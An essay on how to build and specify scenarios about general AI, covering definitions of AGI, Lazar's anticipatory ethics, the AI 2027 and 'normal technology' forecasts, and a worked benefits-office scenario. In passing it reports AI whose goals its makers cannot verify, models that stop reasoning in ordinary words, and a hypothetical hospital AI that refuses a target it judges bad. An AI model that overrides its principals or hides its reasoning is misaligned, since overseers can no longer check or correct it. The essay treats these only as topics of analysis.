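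A small difference in the imagined AI's reliability can greatly change how people could use it. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a mistake at any step spoils the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the job correctly about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the system never catches its own, so one that checks its work would do better. A writer who specifies only "human-level performance" could mean either the 99% system or the 99.9% one, though a hospital would have to watch the first constantly and might leave the second alone.

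### Definitions and what they value

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that people disagree about what AGI means because they disagree about what matters. Philosophers call intelligence a thick concept because the word both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves praise. Anyone who defines AGI must also decide what kind of machine is worth building.

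OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition treats every other kind of work as less important. The AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, wanted a machine that could go into an average American home and make coffee. A program could pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test without a body, whereas making the coffee requires a body but no knowledge of money.

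Other choices are harder to spot. Some definitions require humanlike processes, or even consciousness, while others depend only on results. Most tests examine a system on its own, although people do much of their thinking with other people. Researchers also decide which tasks count. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were then bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they presumably didn't count those abilities among the most important parts.

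Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to define "levels of AGI" neutrally. They modelled the levels on those that engineers use for self-driving cars, and meant them to give everyone a common language for comparing systems, measuring progress and assessing risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best measure of progress may not be the best measure of risk, and that nobody can design a measure of risk without deciding which risks matter. The DeepMind researchers also left out physical tasks without explaining why, though making coffee seems no harder to score than many written tests.

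*Unsocial Intelligence* stretches the idea of a value-laden choice to include choices that affect research funding, and nearly every choice in engineering does. Whether a machine needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results is also a question of fact, as the paper concedes in a footnote. But a writer who borrows a definition also takes on the priorities built into it.

The hospital example shows how much the definition can change a scenario. A writer using OpenAI's definition asks which paid jobs the machine does better than people. The story follows the specialists and the billing office, and is about who receives the money that used to go into wages. A daughter who sits with her father every afternoon doesn't appear in it, because nobody pays her. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an alternative in which intelligence includes working out which goals are worth pursuing. In a story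 based on that definition, the hospital gives the machine a target for sending patients home sooner, and the machine says the target is bad and refuses to meet it. This story is about who may overrule the machine, and what they should do if it is right.

### How far ahead to look

Besides defining the imagined AI, a writer has to decide how far beyond present technology a scenario can go and still teach us anything. The philosopher Seth Lazar suggests a limit in the essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025). Lazar's technological horizon covers the possible futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know about AI now and about the society that will use it. A writer who invents a new society as well as a new machine has to guess far more. If the machine also has nothing in common with existing systems, few rules constrain the guesses, and the only way anyone can influence the machine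 is by stopping research.

Lazar thinks that anticipation is especially useful when four conditions hold:

- The technology is improving quickly.
- Discoveries could reach the whole of society soon after researchers make them.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have some means of influencing those outcomes in advance.

He finds the first and third conditions easy to establish for AI, but admits that the second is contentious. Google's original search method took about five years to get from doctoral research to hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, Facebook could take a new click-prediction method from a conference to 700 million users within months. AI companies can now put a new model into software people already have by sending out an update. As for the fourth condition, an ethicist can't do much about a drug's side effects, but the people who build AI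 agents can make them safer if they know what to guard against. This condition holds best for ethicists whom the builders listen to, since others have to persuade a company or a government first.

Lazar doesn't want writers to predict how everything will turn out. Earlier critics expected recommendation algorithms to shut everyone in an echo chamber, because the technology made it possible, and the results turned out to be much more complicated. A writer should instead pick out one feature of a system and ask what it would make more or less likely, given the laws, companies and habits that we have. The answer is a particular hazard or opportunity, and it leaves room for people to do something about it. Lazar therefore thinks that this kind of work escapes technological determinism. (He also rejects the complaint that it distracts people from present harms.)

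His running example is the AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out long tasks without supervision. In 2025 it was unclear whether agents would stay too unreliable to use, learn to operate a computer as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. Lazar could identify a hazard without predicting which would happen. An agent lets whoever it works for do more, and a few large platform companies already have a lot of power over their users. If those companies supply the agents, power will tend to concentrate further. Lazar says people can resist this tendency, for instance by building agents that answer to the user instead of the platform. Agents have since become reliable enough for long tasks, and the hazard is still worth worrying about, which supports the method.

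Lazar uses software that makes decisions about people as an example of how anticipation can prevent harm. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning would lead to discrimination. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their work might have feared, and Lazar gives the warnings much of the credit. He may be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. To tell which explanation is correct, we would need to compare organizations that took the advice with those that ignored it.

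Lazar then turns to "transformative AI", which would quickly change nearly every part of society and have abilities whose effects we can't foresee in detail. He describes three ways to write about it. The first and most cautious is to take someone else's vision, such as a company's, and criticize it on its own terms. If a company promises safe superintelligence, the writer can ask how citizens would keep democratic control of it, since even a perfectly safe system might take control of society away from people.

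The next approach is to look for assumptions that would stop being true. Much political theory assumes that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. A software agent that counted as a person could copy itself or merge with another agent. To add an example to Lazar's, "one person, one vote" would then favour whoever could afford the most copies. The writer can show philosophers and lawyers what they will need to fix without designing a new voting system.

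The most ambitious approach is to work out a moral or political theory for the transformed society itself. Lazar thinks this is very risky, but more defensible when the writer explains step by step how the present could become that society. A description of life ten years after general AI arrives gives readers much less to check if it leaves out those steps.

### Will the future be similar enough?

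Lazar suspects that even transformative AI lies within the horizon, for two main reasons. If it arrives in the next decade, it will probably have much the same design as existing systems and come from the same companies. The main institutions of society will also probably still be recognizable.

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Lazar points out that R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, has much the same architecture as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. But GPT-2 wrote paragraphs that soon wandered off the subject, while R1 could work through a mathematical problem and backtrack when it reached a dead end. Someone who understood GPT-2's architecture perfectly could not have predicted R1's abilities from it. Lazar also recalls that in 2022 many people thought a machine would need general intelligence to master language, and that until recently one could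 plausibly argue that language models had built-in limits. Hazards like the one in Lazar's agent example are easier to predict, since an agent that serves its owner raises that problem at almost any level of skill.

The second reason depends on how fast AI progresses. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI improving so fast that everything else barely changes by comparison. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes this as full superintelligence arriving in "a normal human world". Lazar's expectation about institutions is therefore safest if progress is very fast, but that is also when the machines change most. In *AI 2027* they soon stop reasoning in ordinary words, and their makers retrain them every day. If progress is slow, the machines stay familiar, but society has decades to change. A writer can therefore keep both the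 machines and the institutions roughly as they are only when imagining the near future.

Lazar concludes that if his two expectations are wrong, anticipating transformative AI is "neither feasible nor urgent". It follows that anticipation isn't feasible, but not that it isn't urgent. An upheaval may well be more urgent if nobody can foresee it, though it calls for a different response, such as Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that we can reverse.

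### Two sets of assumptions

*AI 2027* is mainly a forecast, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project. The story follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that uses its AI to do AI research. In early 2026 its system makes the search for better algorithms 50% faster than it would be without AI, and in January 2027 a new version makes it three times as fast. By March OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a third version, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Even so, the search is only four times as fast, because experiments take time and good judgment about which ones to run is still scarce.

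In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society a great deal, but slowly, as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's slides of the same title separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then make products from it, such as a program that helps people write code. Finally, people take up the products and change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, and testing the model doesn't show whether the product will be useful.

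| | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Grows faster and faster once AI does AI research, with superhuman programming by March 2027 | Goes far beyond the level of 2025, but without a sudden takeoff |
| Reliability | Poor in 2025. In early 2026 the AI is like "a scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management | Test scores say little about it, and turning a capable model into a dependable product takes long work |
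| Cost | The best agents cost hundreds of dollars a month, but the price of any given ability falls quickly | No particular price. Reorganizing work around AI is a large part of the effort |
| Adoption | Fastest inside the AI company. By late 2026 AI has taken some jobs and created others | Gradual, over decades, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous |
| Control | The company can't verify its AI's goals, and China steals a model. The story ends in either a race or a slowdown | People keep control largely through limits outside the AI, such as laws and the way organizations work |

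The two accounts differ most over where AI has to be used before it matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Employers, regulators and the public therefore get many chances to shape what happens. In the other account, the company OpenBrain keeps its second system secret and uses it for its own research. The system's effects don't depend on a hospital or ministry buying it, and nearly all the chances to intervene lie inside one company. A scenario writer who assumes that deployment is slow should therefore specify who is deploying the AI.

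The difficult step in Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario is from AI progress in the laboratory to change in the rest of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that excels at AI research still has to wait for a clinical trial to finish. A writer who assumes that an AI much cleverer than humans could get around such limits should state that assumption separately.

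An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a technology isn't normal merely because its effects arrive gradually. That is correct, and a writer should not treat a slow start as evidence about what comes later. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a very weak claim about how AI affects society, and say that it doesn't depend on any particular effect. Yet their original essay offered "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and advice. A writer can easily accept the weak claim but needs the prediction to build a scenario.

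A writer doesn't have to accept either set whole. For example, a writer can combine fast capability growth with slow adoption outside the AI companies, and can combine either with strong or weak control. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges its scenarios by the speed of progress and by how many organizations control the most advanced systems.

### How the assumptions have held up

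The year in the title of *AI 2027* misled some readers. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year can fall before the median when the forecaster thinks that AGI might take much longer than expected but can't come much sooner.

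Their dates then moved several times. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up.

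By August the team had lost confidence in one of its measures, the length of programming task that an AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to complete to count as an automated coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, subtract one, and see how long the remainder takes to double. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings take it to 2, which means the engineers work three times as fast.

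The largest revision came in November. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which put AI's effect on the pace of progress five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by then had been less than 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace every human researcher at an AI company, unless people deliberately slow its development.

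So in less than two years the same team moved its forecast from 2027 to later dates and back again. A scenario that depended on the exact year would have seemed out of date and then timely, though its argument had not changed. This is a good reason to specify what a machine can do and leave out the date, unless the conclusion depends on the date.

The November estimate poses the most difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of a fast takeoff. It doesn't refute them, since a doubling of speed isn't yet a takeoff, and they say their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself. But writers now need to give a reason for assuming that capabilities will progress slowly. In "The Plateau", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, the models of 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning. Models now prove famous theorems, which rules out that scenario, although progress could still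 plateau later, at a much higher level.

The team's predictions about society, though, have been poor. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review found that *AI 2027* had been largely right about leading AI companies' revenue, spending on data centres and AI's ability to write code and hack, but badly wrong about social, economic and regulatory change. Until shortly before then, an independent tracker that breaks the story into 66 testable claims had put progress at about 70% of the scenario's pace. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same pattern in an essay about 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions were eerily accurate, but its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded.

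Narayanan and Kapoor take this as support for their view that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. Few people foresaw that chatbots which flatter their users would draw some of them into delusions. Many people warned that AI was about to swing elections, but as of September 2025 it hadn't. These failures make social predictions from either camp less credible, including the prediction that adoption will take decades.

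### Most forecasters expected too little

Choosing modest assumptions about AI's capabilities to avoid hype would have been a mistake in 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with ordinary members of the public. AI specialists came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

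Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors were. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result formally. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

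One of his explanations is useful to anyone who writes down a number. When progress works by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects two more points each period will predict 20% after eight more periods. If the score keeps doubling, it will pass 30% after three.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at another survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The same people underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills, expecting 62% when the best result was 82%. A writer who relies on "expert opinion" should therefore check which experts, and over what period.

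People are also too sure of their forecasts. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. Both cautious and enthusiastic readers could have avoided this by giving wider ranges.

Todd found no similar underestimate of the effect on the whole economy. Most forecasters had expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This doesn't settle which set of assumptions is right, because even *AI 2027* describes only limited job losses by late 2026. In that scenario, the largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning at about $65 billion. Customers were buying AI faster than in the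 fast scenario, even though the economy as a whole had hardly changed. A writer today would do well to assume that the imagined AI is very capable, and to argue separately for each claim about what society does with it.

### A specification to fill in

The form below lists what readers need to know about the machine. The right-hand column describes an example, a diagnostic system like List's extended to general desk work. Its entries are assumptions, not estimates.

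| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | What it can do, and who it compares with | Any desk work in the hospital, as well as an experienced doctor or manager. No physical work |
| Reliability | How often it fails, in what way, and who would notice | One serious error in 1,000 cases (range: 100 to 10,000), usually plausible enough to get past a tired doctor |
| Cost and speed | Price compared with a person, and how many copies can run | A tenth of the cost of staff, with up to 500 copies at once |
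| Freedom to act | What it may do without asking, and whether it can question its goals | Orders tests but not drugs. It can object to a target but has to follow it |
| Adoption | Who uses it, how soon, and who doesn't | Half the hospitals in the region within five years, but few family doctors |
| Control | Who owns it, inspects it and can stop it | A foreign company owns it. The hospital can switch it off, but no longer employs enough night staff to manage without it |
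| Held constant | What stays as it is today | Medical liability law, hospital budgets, the training of doctors |
| Link to the present | The nearest existing system, and what would have to change | Current AI agents, with access to all patient records and a better record on rare diseases |

A scenario that only tests a concept can leave most of the rows blank, but one meant as a warning needs every row filled in and evidence for the last. The writer should then change one entry and check whether the conclusion still holds. Suppose the hospital handles 200 cases a day. If there is one serious error in every 1,000 cases, the staff see an error about every five days and learn to look for the next one. If there is one in every 10,000, they see an error about every 50 days, and by then many may have stopped checking.

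## Writing the scenario step by step

A specification like the one for the hospital describes a machine on its first day. Afterwards, people argue about the machine, change the rules around it, and sometimes change their minds about what was wrong with it. A writer who only lists the machine's consequences leaves out these responses and returns to technological determinism. A techno-moral scenario is instead a story in which technology and moral norms change each other over several years.

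*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2011) gives a procedure for writing a scenario. Ordinary scenario studies had disappointed researchers in this field, and 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, lists the complaints on a project page. Technologists supply most of the content, so moral questions come in haphazardly. People in the imagined future never disagree, and they have the same moral beliefs as people today, even after years of living with the technology.

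The writer starts with a practice as it is now, including the norms people follow in it. The writer then introduces the technology and works out what people would argue about and how they might settle the argument. That settlement becomes the starting point for the next round.

The scenario is set in a city benefits office where a general AI agent takes over the whole job of deciding claims. The city and all the figures given for it below are invented.

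### Hard and soft impacts

Suppose the agent underpays a tenant by €90 a month. Swierstra (2015) calls such impacts hard, meaning that they are quantifiable, uncontroversially harmful, and directly caused by the technology. Explosions and pollution are the usual examples.

Now suppose claimants stop feeling that anyone at the office knows them. This is a soft impact, an effect on roles, norms, values or identities. It is hard to quantify, some claimants may be glad of it, and their own behaviour is part of the cause.

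Soft impacts can be enormous. By the standards of the 1950s, the contraceptive pill threatened chastity and the "natural" hierarchy between the sexes. Swierstra points out that the pessimists predicted the effects correctly. But sexual morality changed along with the technology, and most people now see emancipation in what the pessimists called decay. A careful study in 1955 could have got all the facts right and still classed as harms what we now consider benefits.

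The line between hard and soft effects also moves. Being "unnatural" used to count as a clear harm, while hardly anyone noticed whether a product was sustainable. Engineers and policymakers now treat unsustainability as the clear harm and pay little attention to unnaturalness. Swierstra considers the distinction largely rhetorical, because officials and companies use it to decide which effects they will answer for. In the benefits office, the city's contract with the AI company would surely specify an error rate. It would probably not cover whether claimants feel able to complain, although that affects how many errors get corrected.

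An analyst can assess a hard impact by multiplying the chance of a harm by its size. Soft impacts are changes in what people do, and they depend on how people respond to the technology and to one another. Swierstra concludes that anticipating them requires writing a story, which readers can still test against what they know about engineering and human psychology.

### The first case study

Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding tried their method on biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for experimenting on humans. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, reports that their scenario is set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. It follows developments in molecular medicine and projects several changes in the moral practices around medical experiments.

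The subject was a good choice because those practices depend on a line between treating patients and studying them. To take my own example, a sensor in the body that reports to a hospital's researchers all day would be enough to blur that line.

A patient with such a sensor is both receiving treatment and taking part in an experiment, and somebody has to decide whether consent given this year covers a question researchers think of next year. The rules would have to change even if the sensor is perfectly safe.

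The study produced a worked story and a reusable procedure. The story was meant to be plausible "without succumbing to predictive claims", so it would be unfair to judge it as a forecast, even though most of the twenty years it covers have now passed. The same researchers, Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink, also applied the approach to genetic screening for common diseases in *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality*.

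### The office before the agent

The first step is hard because people follow most of their norms without noticing. Swierstra asks students to write down the norms they are following in class. They mention coming on time, listening respectfully and turning off their phones, and then realize there must be many more they can't name. Caseworkers would have the same trouble if a writer asked about their values, so it is probably better to ask them when a colleague last did something that "isn't done".

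Arnaldi, in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios*, explains that the method's creators look for morality on three levels. For the benefits office, a writer might note the following:

- **Principles:** People in need should get what the law promises them, and the office should treat like cases alike.
- **Rules and institutions:** Claimants get written reasons and can appeal. A caseworker may waive a rule in cases of exceptional hardship.
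- **Daily dealings:** When a payslip is missing, a decent caseworker rings the claimant before refusing the claim.

Nobody would think of putting the phone call in a contract, so it is the norm most likely to disappear unnoticed.

Arnaldi also has writers describe the economic setting and look up earlier disputes. This city is short of money and can't find enough caseworkers. The obvious earlier dispute is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back everything they had received. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

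### Putting the agent to work

The agent interviews claimants, collects documents, calls landlords and employers, applies the rules, judges hardship and writes the letters. The city rents the agent from a company. Benefits law and the number of claims stay the same.

| Invented figures, per year | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Caseworkers | 80 | 0 |
| Appeals officers | 6 | 6 |
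| Refusals and cuts | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| Wrong decisions | 8% | 2% |
| Share of wrong decisions that go against the claimant | Half | Half |
| Share of wronged claimants who appeal | 25% | 10% |
| All appeals | 1,200 | 480 |

For this calculation, we assume that the appeals officers always reach the right answer. Under the old system, the office gets 3,840 claims wrong, and 1,920 of those mistakes go against the claimant. A quarter of those claimants appeal and win, which leaves 1,440 without money they are owed. The agent gets 960 claims wrong, 480 of them against the claimant. Only 48 of those claimants appeal and win, so 432 don't get the money they are owed.

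The agent therefore leaves about 1,000 fewer people short of money each year, a big improvement that a critical scenario would be dishonest to leave out. But a wronged claimant's chance of getting the mistake corrected has fallen from one in four to one in ten. The scenario assumes that the chance fell because the agent's letters are so clear and patient that people believe them. If a quarter of wronged claimants still appealed, 360 would lose out instead of 432, so the increased trust in the office, a soft impact, leaves 72 more people short of money.

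A writer should also check how much the case for using the agent depends on its accuracy. If one wronged claimant in ten appeals, the agent does better than the caseworkers as long as it gets fewer than about 6.7% of claims wrong, so the case doesn't depend on the exact figure of 2%.

The appeals officers' work changes too. They used to find for the claimant in 480 of 1,200 appeals, or 40%. Now they do so in 48 of 480, or 10%, and they may start to open each file expecting the claimant to be wrong. The officers learned the job as caseworkers, a position that no longer exists in the office.

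### Finding the arguments

A writer can borrow from earlier debates to work out what people would say about this. Swierstra and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, collected arguments that recur whenever a new technology appears. The debate usually begins with promised consequences. Critics can reply that the promise won't come true, that it will cost too much, or that the supposed benefit isn't one. Some deaf people made this last argument about implants that would let them hear. If that doesn't settle the matter, people turn to rights and duties, to justice, or to what makes a good life. The technology's promoters then try to bring the discussion back to consequences, which are easier to measure and manage.

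Each argument tends to provoke a particular reply, so a writer who has one can usually find the next.

| Pattern | Claim | Reply | Answer to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The agent makes a quarter as many mistakes | People are less likely to get its mistakes corrected | Then have it help claimants to appeal |
| Rights and duties | Claimants have a right to a decision by a person | They have a right to a correct decision, and people got 8% wrong | They also need someone they can hold to account |
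| Justice | Poor people get a machine while rich people still deal with humans | Poor people suffered most from the old mistakes | Then try it on rich people's tax returns first |
| The good life | Asking for help should bring citizens together | Many people find it less embarrassing to tell a machine | Then the city should do something about the embarrassment |

People also argue about novelty. Promoters call a technology revolutionary to attract support, then say it is nothing new when critics mention unknown dangers. The mayor might announce the first office of its kind in Europe, and six months later a spokesman might explain that the city has used software since the 1980s. A critic can then ask whether the old software was acceptable.

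Other arguments are about moral change. Supporters say that people will get used to the agent. Opponents fear that they will, and say that a city that lets a machine decide on benefits will later let it decide who keeps their children. The Dutch Embryo Act allowed for the kind of change supporters expect. It banned the creation of embryos for research but required a review after five years, in case moral views had changed.

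Brey objects that the method finds the disputes people are likely to have, which may not be the ones they ought to have. Complicated technology can hide a serious problem, and people can quarrel over a misunderstanding. The benefits office shows that he is right, because most of the 432 people who lose out don't know it and so wouldn't start an argument. A writer who relied on the patterns of argument might miss them, even though the arithmetic reveals them. Writers should therefore look for people who lose without noticing. A checklist of ethical issues, such as the nine-item list that Palm and Hansson proposed in 2006, can help because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

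### Settling the dispute in two ways

The writer next has to choose plausible settlements, which should be closer to what the philosopher Jeroen Hopster calls "realistic possibilities" than to merely imaginable outcomes. Boenink allows for two or more settlements of the same controversy, in which case the story branches.

Arnaldi suggests building the branches on different ideas of responsibility. A society can look for someone at fault and punish them, or compensate victims whoever is to blame. It can hold back a technology whose dangers are uncertain, or have everyone involved share in steering it. Arnaldi's trial scenario is about Frans, a Dutch financial analyst whose boss wants him to have a brain implant. In one version people sue the manufacturers and employers, and in another the manufacturers' insurance pays for malfunctions. Both versions end with Frans thinking of his mortgage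 and taking the implant. Pressure at work may matter more than liability law, but a reader learns little about the two ideas of responsibility if they make no difference to what Frans does.

The branches for the benefits office start from the same mistake. Rita Bakker, who is 58 and works in a school kitchen, receives three months' back pay at once. The agent treats this as a permanent rise and cuts her housing benefit by €90 a month. The letter is polite and clear, and she assumes it is right. Then a local newspaper finds thirty kitchen workers who received the same letter.

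The council decides that a claim can be refused or cut only if a named official has read the file and will answer for the decision. Caseworkers used to spend two hours on a claim. At that rate, 14,400 refusals and cuts take 28,800 hours, or a year's work for 24 officials at 1,200 hours each, so the city rehires 24 of its old caseworkers. They each read three files a day, and about one in 30 is wrong. One of the caseworkers, Dennis Vos, rings Rita to apologize.

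In the fourth year the finance department points out that the officials nearly always agree with the agent. It cuts the reading time to 20 minutes, so four officials are enough, and Dennis now signs 18 decisions a day. When he misses a mistake, the claimant's lawyer holds him personally responsible. He has also noticed that he spends his whole day saying no, because the agent grants claims by itself. Nobody planned this, and caseworkers used to say yes to 70% of claimants. He resigns. People who had campaigned for signatures begin to call them cruel, because the officials take the blame for decisions they have no time to make. The council gives up the signatures and puts the officials in charge of hardship cases instead. By the sixth year most people in the city think that it is acceptable for a machine to apply rules, but that only a person may waive them.

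**Nobody is to blame.** The council decides to pay every wronged claimant the missing money plus €500, without looking for a culprit. Each year, two auditors re-decide a random sample of 1,200 refusals and cuts, and find about 40 mistakes. Many come from a few misreadings, such as the one about back pay. The company corrects these, and the agent goes through all 14,400 cases again over a weekend. Suppose this review finds 300 of the 480 wronged claimants, which costs €150,000 in extra payments. Rita gets her money without requesting it. When she asks who made the mistake, the agent explains clearly that nobody did.

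The agent also treats like cases alike. Once it has waived a rule for one family in hardship, it waives it for every family in the same position, and the council ends up paying for what is in effect a new benefit that it never voted for. Then the city tries to recover money from people whom the agent overpaid. A tenants' group asks why the city's mistakes are nobody's fault when claimants have to pay fines for theirs. The council has no good answer, and by the sixth year it has abolished fines for honest mistakes. People now talk about a wrong decision the way they talk about a late train. Rita's neighbour, whose mistake resembled nobody else's, has been €60 a month short since the third year. He hasn't appealed because he believes, as everyone does, that the audit catches mistakes.

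If an official with two hours per file catches three out of four mistakes, the first branch initially leaves 120 people wronged. The second leaves 180 before any appeals, but needs two auditors instead of 24 officials. A councillor could reasonably prefer either. The first also becomes much worse when the city cuts the time officials have to read each file, though a real council could guard against that in advance.

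In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Alfred Nordmann rejects this way of thinking about the future. He argues that people who have lived with a technology will have different values from ours and that we can't imagine ourselves as those people, so judging their technology by our standards is paternalistic. He prefers to imagine alternative worlds that make no claim to be the future, which we can judge as visitors would. His objection is strong for a story set a century from now but weaker for one that covers six years, because most of the people in it are already adults and readers can follow each change of mind. Still, the council could easily take his advice and treat the branches as two arrangements it could adopt now.

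### Danaher's map of values

With only two branches, the writer may have missed a more important one. The philosopher John Danaher starts instead with the range of possibilities. His *Axiological Futurism* proposes a systematic study of the values that future societies could have. An axiology is an account of what is good or bad, who counts morally, and what matters most. It can change when people add or remove a good, count more or fewer beings morally, or alter their priorities. Danaher wants to map the possible axiologies and find out what moves societies from one to another, using history, psychology and comparisons between cultures. He calls this informed speculation, not science.

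His own map is a triangle. One corner is a society that relies on the intelligence of individuals and values self-reliance and responsibility. In the second, people solve problems as groups and value solidarity. In the third, machines do the important thinking, and people value leisure and abundance. Real societies lie in between. Danaher adapted the idea from the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the way a society obtains its energy shapes its values. Farming societies, for example, depended on heavy manual labour and came to justify inequalities that foragers would have resisted. Danaher admits that his triangle is too simple and has only one technological cause of change.

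The techno-moral scenario is much better than Danaher's triangle for a decision about a particular institution, such as how many officials a council should hire. The triangle doesn't show who would object to a change, or what they would settle for. It is more useful for a question that no single institution can answer, such as what people might respect one another for if machines did most of the work. It also protects against a weakness Danaher sees in much speculation by single authors, who follow one technology to one or two consequences and ignore the rest.

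A smaller map can also improve a scenario. Danaher describes how Christian List and Laura Valentini sorted theories of freedom. Some theories count you as unfree only when someone actually interferes with you, while others also count you as unfree when someone merely could. Suppose Rita now gets the right amount every month. She has no complaint under the first kind of theory, but she does under the second, because the company could alter the agent tomorrow and change the decisions on all 48,000 claims. The old caseworkers could be unfair too, but only to their own claimants. Neither branch of the scenario deals with this problem, so the writer has a reason to add a third, in which the city owns the agent.

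### Which conclusions need general AI

The writer can see what the general AI contributes by replacing it with ordinary software. In this version, the software checks documents, recommends decisions and drafts letters, while caseworkers still interview claimants and judge hardship.

| Conclusion | Does it depend on general AI? |
|---|---|
| Fewer wronged people appeal because the letters persuade them | No. A language model can write such letters |
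| Officials sign decisions they have no time to check | No. The system only has to be right most of the time |
| One misreading affects many people at once | No. Very simple software can do this |
| The remaining staff only say no | No. Automatic approval of easy claims is enough |
| The company could change every decision at once | Partly. Caseworkers could resist a bad recommendation, if they noticed it |
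| Nobody at the office can decide a claim any more | Mostly. Staff who still interview claimants keep much of the skill |
| Exceptions turn into general rules | Yes, in this story. The same system has to judge every hardship case |
| People come to think that only a person may waive a rule | Yes. Nobody needs such a norm until a machine could do it |

Today's agents can probably do much of a caseworker's job already, so the last few rows may depend less on further progress than on whether a city hands them the whole job.

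The first four conclusions don't need an imagined machine. Danaher cites Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2017), which argues that poorer communities already live under far more algorithmic surveillance and control than richer ones. A writer who cares mainly about those conclusions should study existing offices. For instance, a city could easily test the assumption about appeals. It could send half its refused claimants letters written by a language model and the other half letters written by caseworkers, have someone check all the decisions, and count how many wrongly refused people in each group appeal.

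## Reading scenarios written by companies and forecasters

A critic can start by critiquing an existing vision of general AI instead of inventing a scenario, since companies, forecasters and campaigners have already described general AI at length. Lazar considers this the most cautious way to write about transformative AI. It also has a practical advantage, because people with money and power may already be acting on a company's scenario, unlike one the critic invents.

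### A procedure

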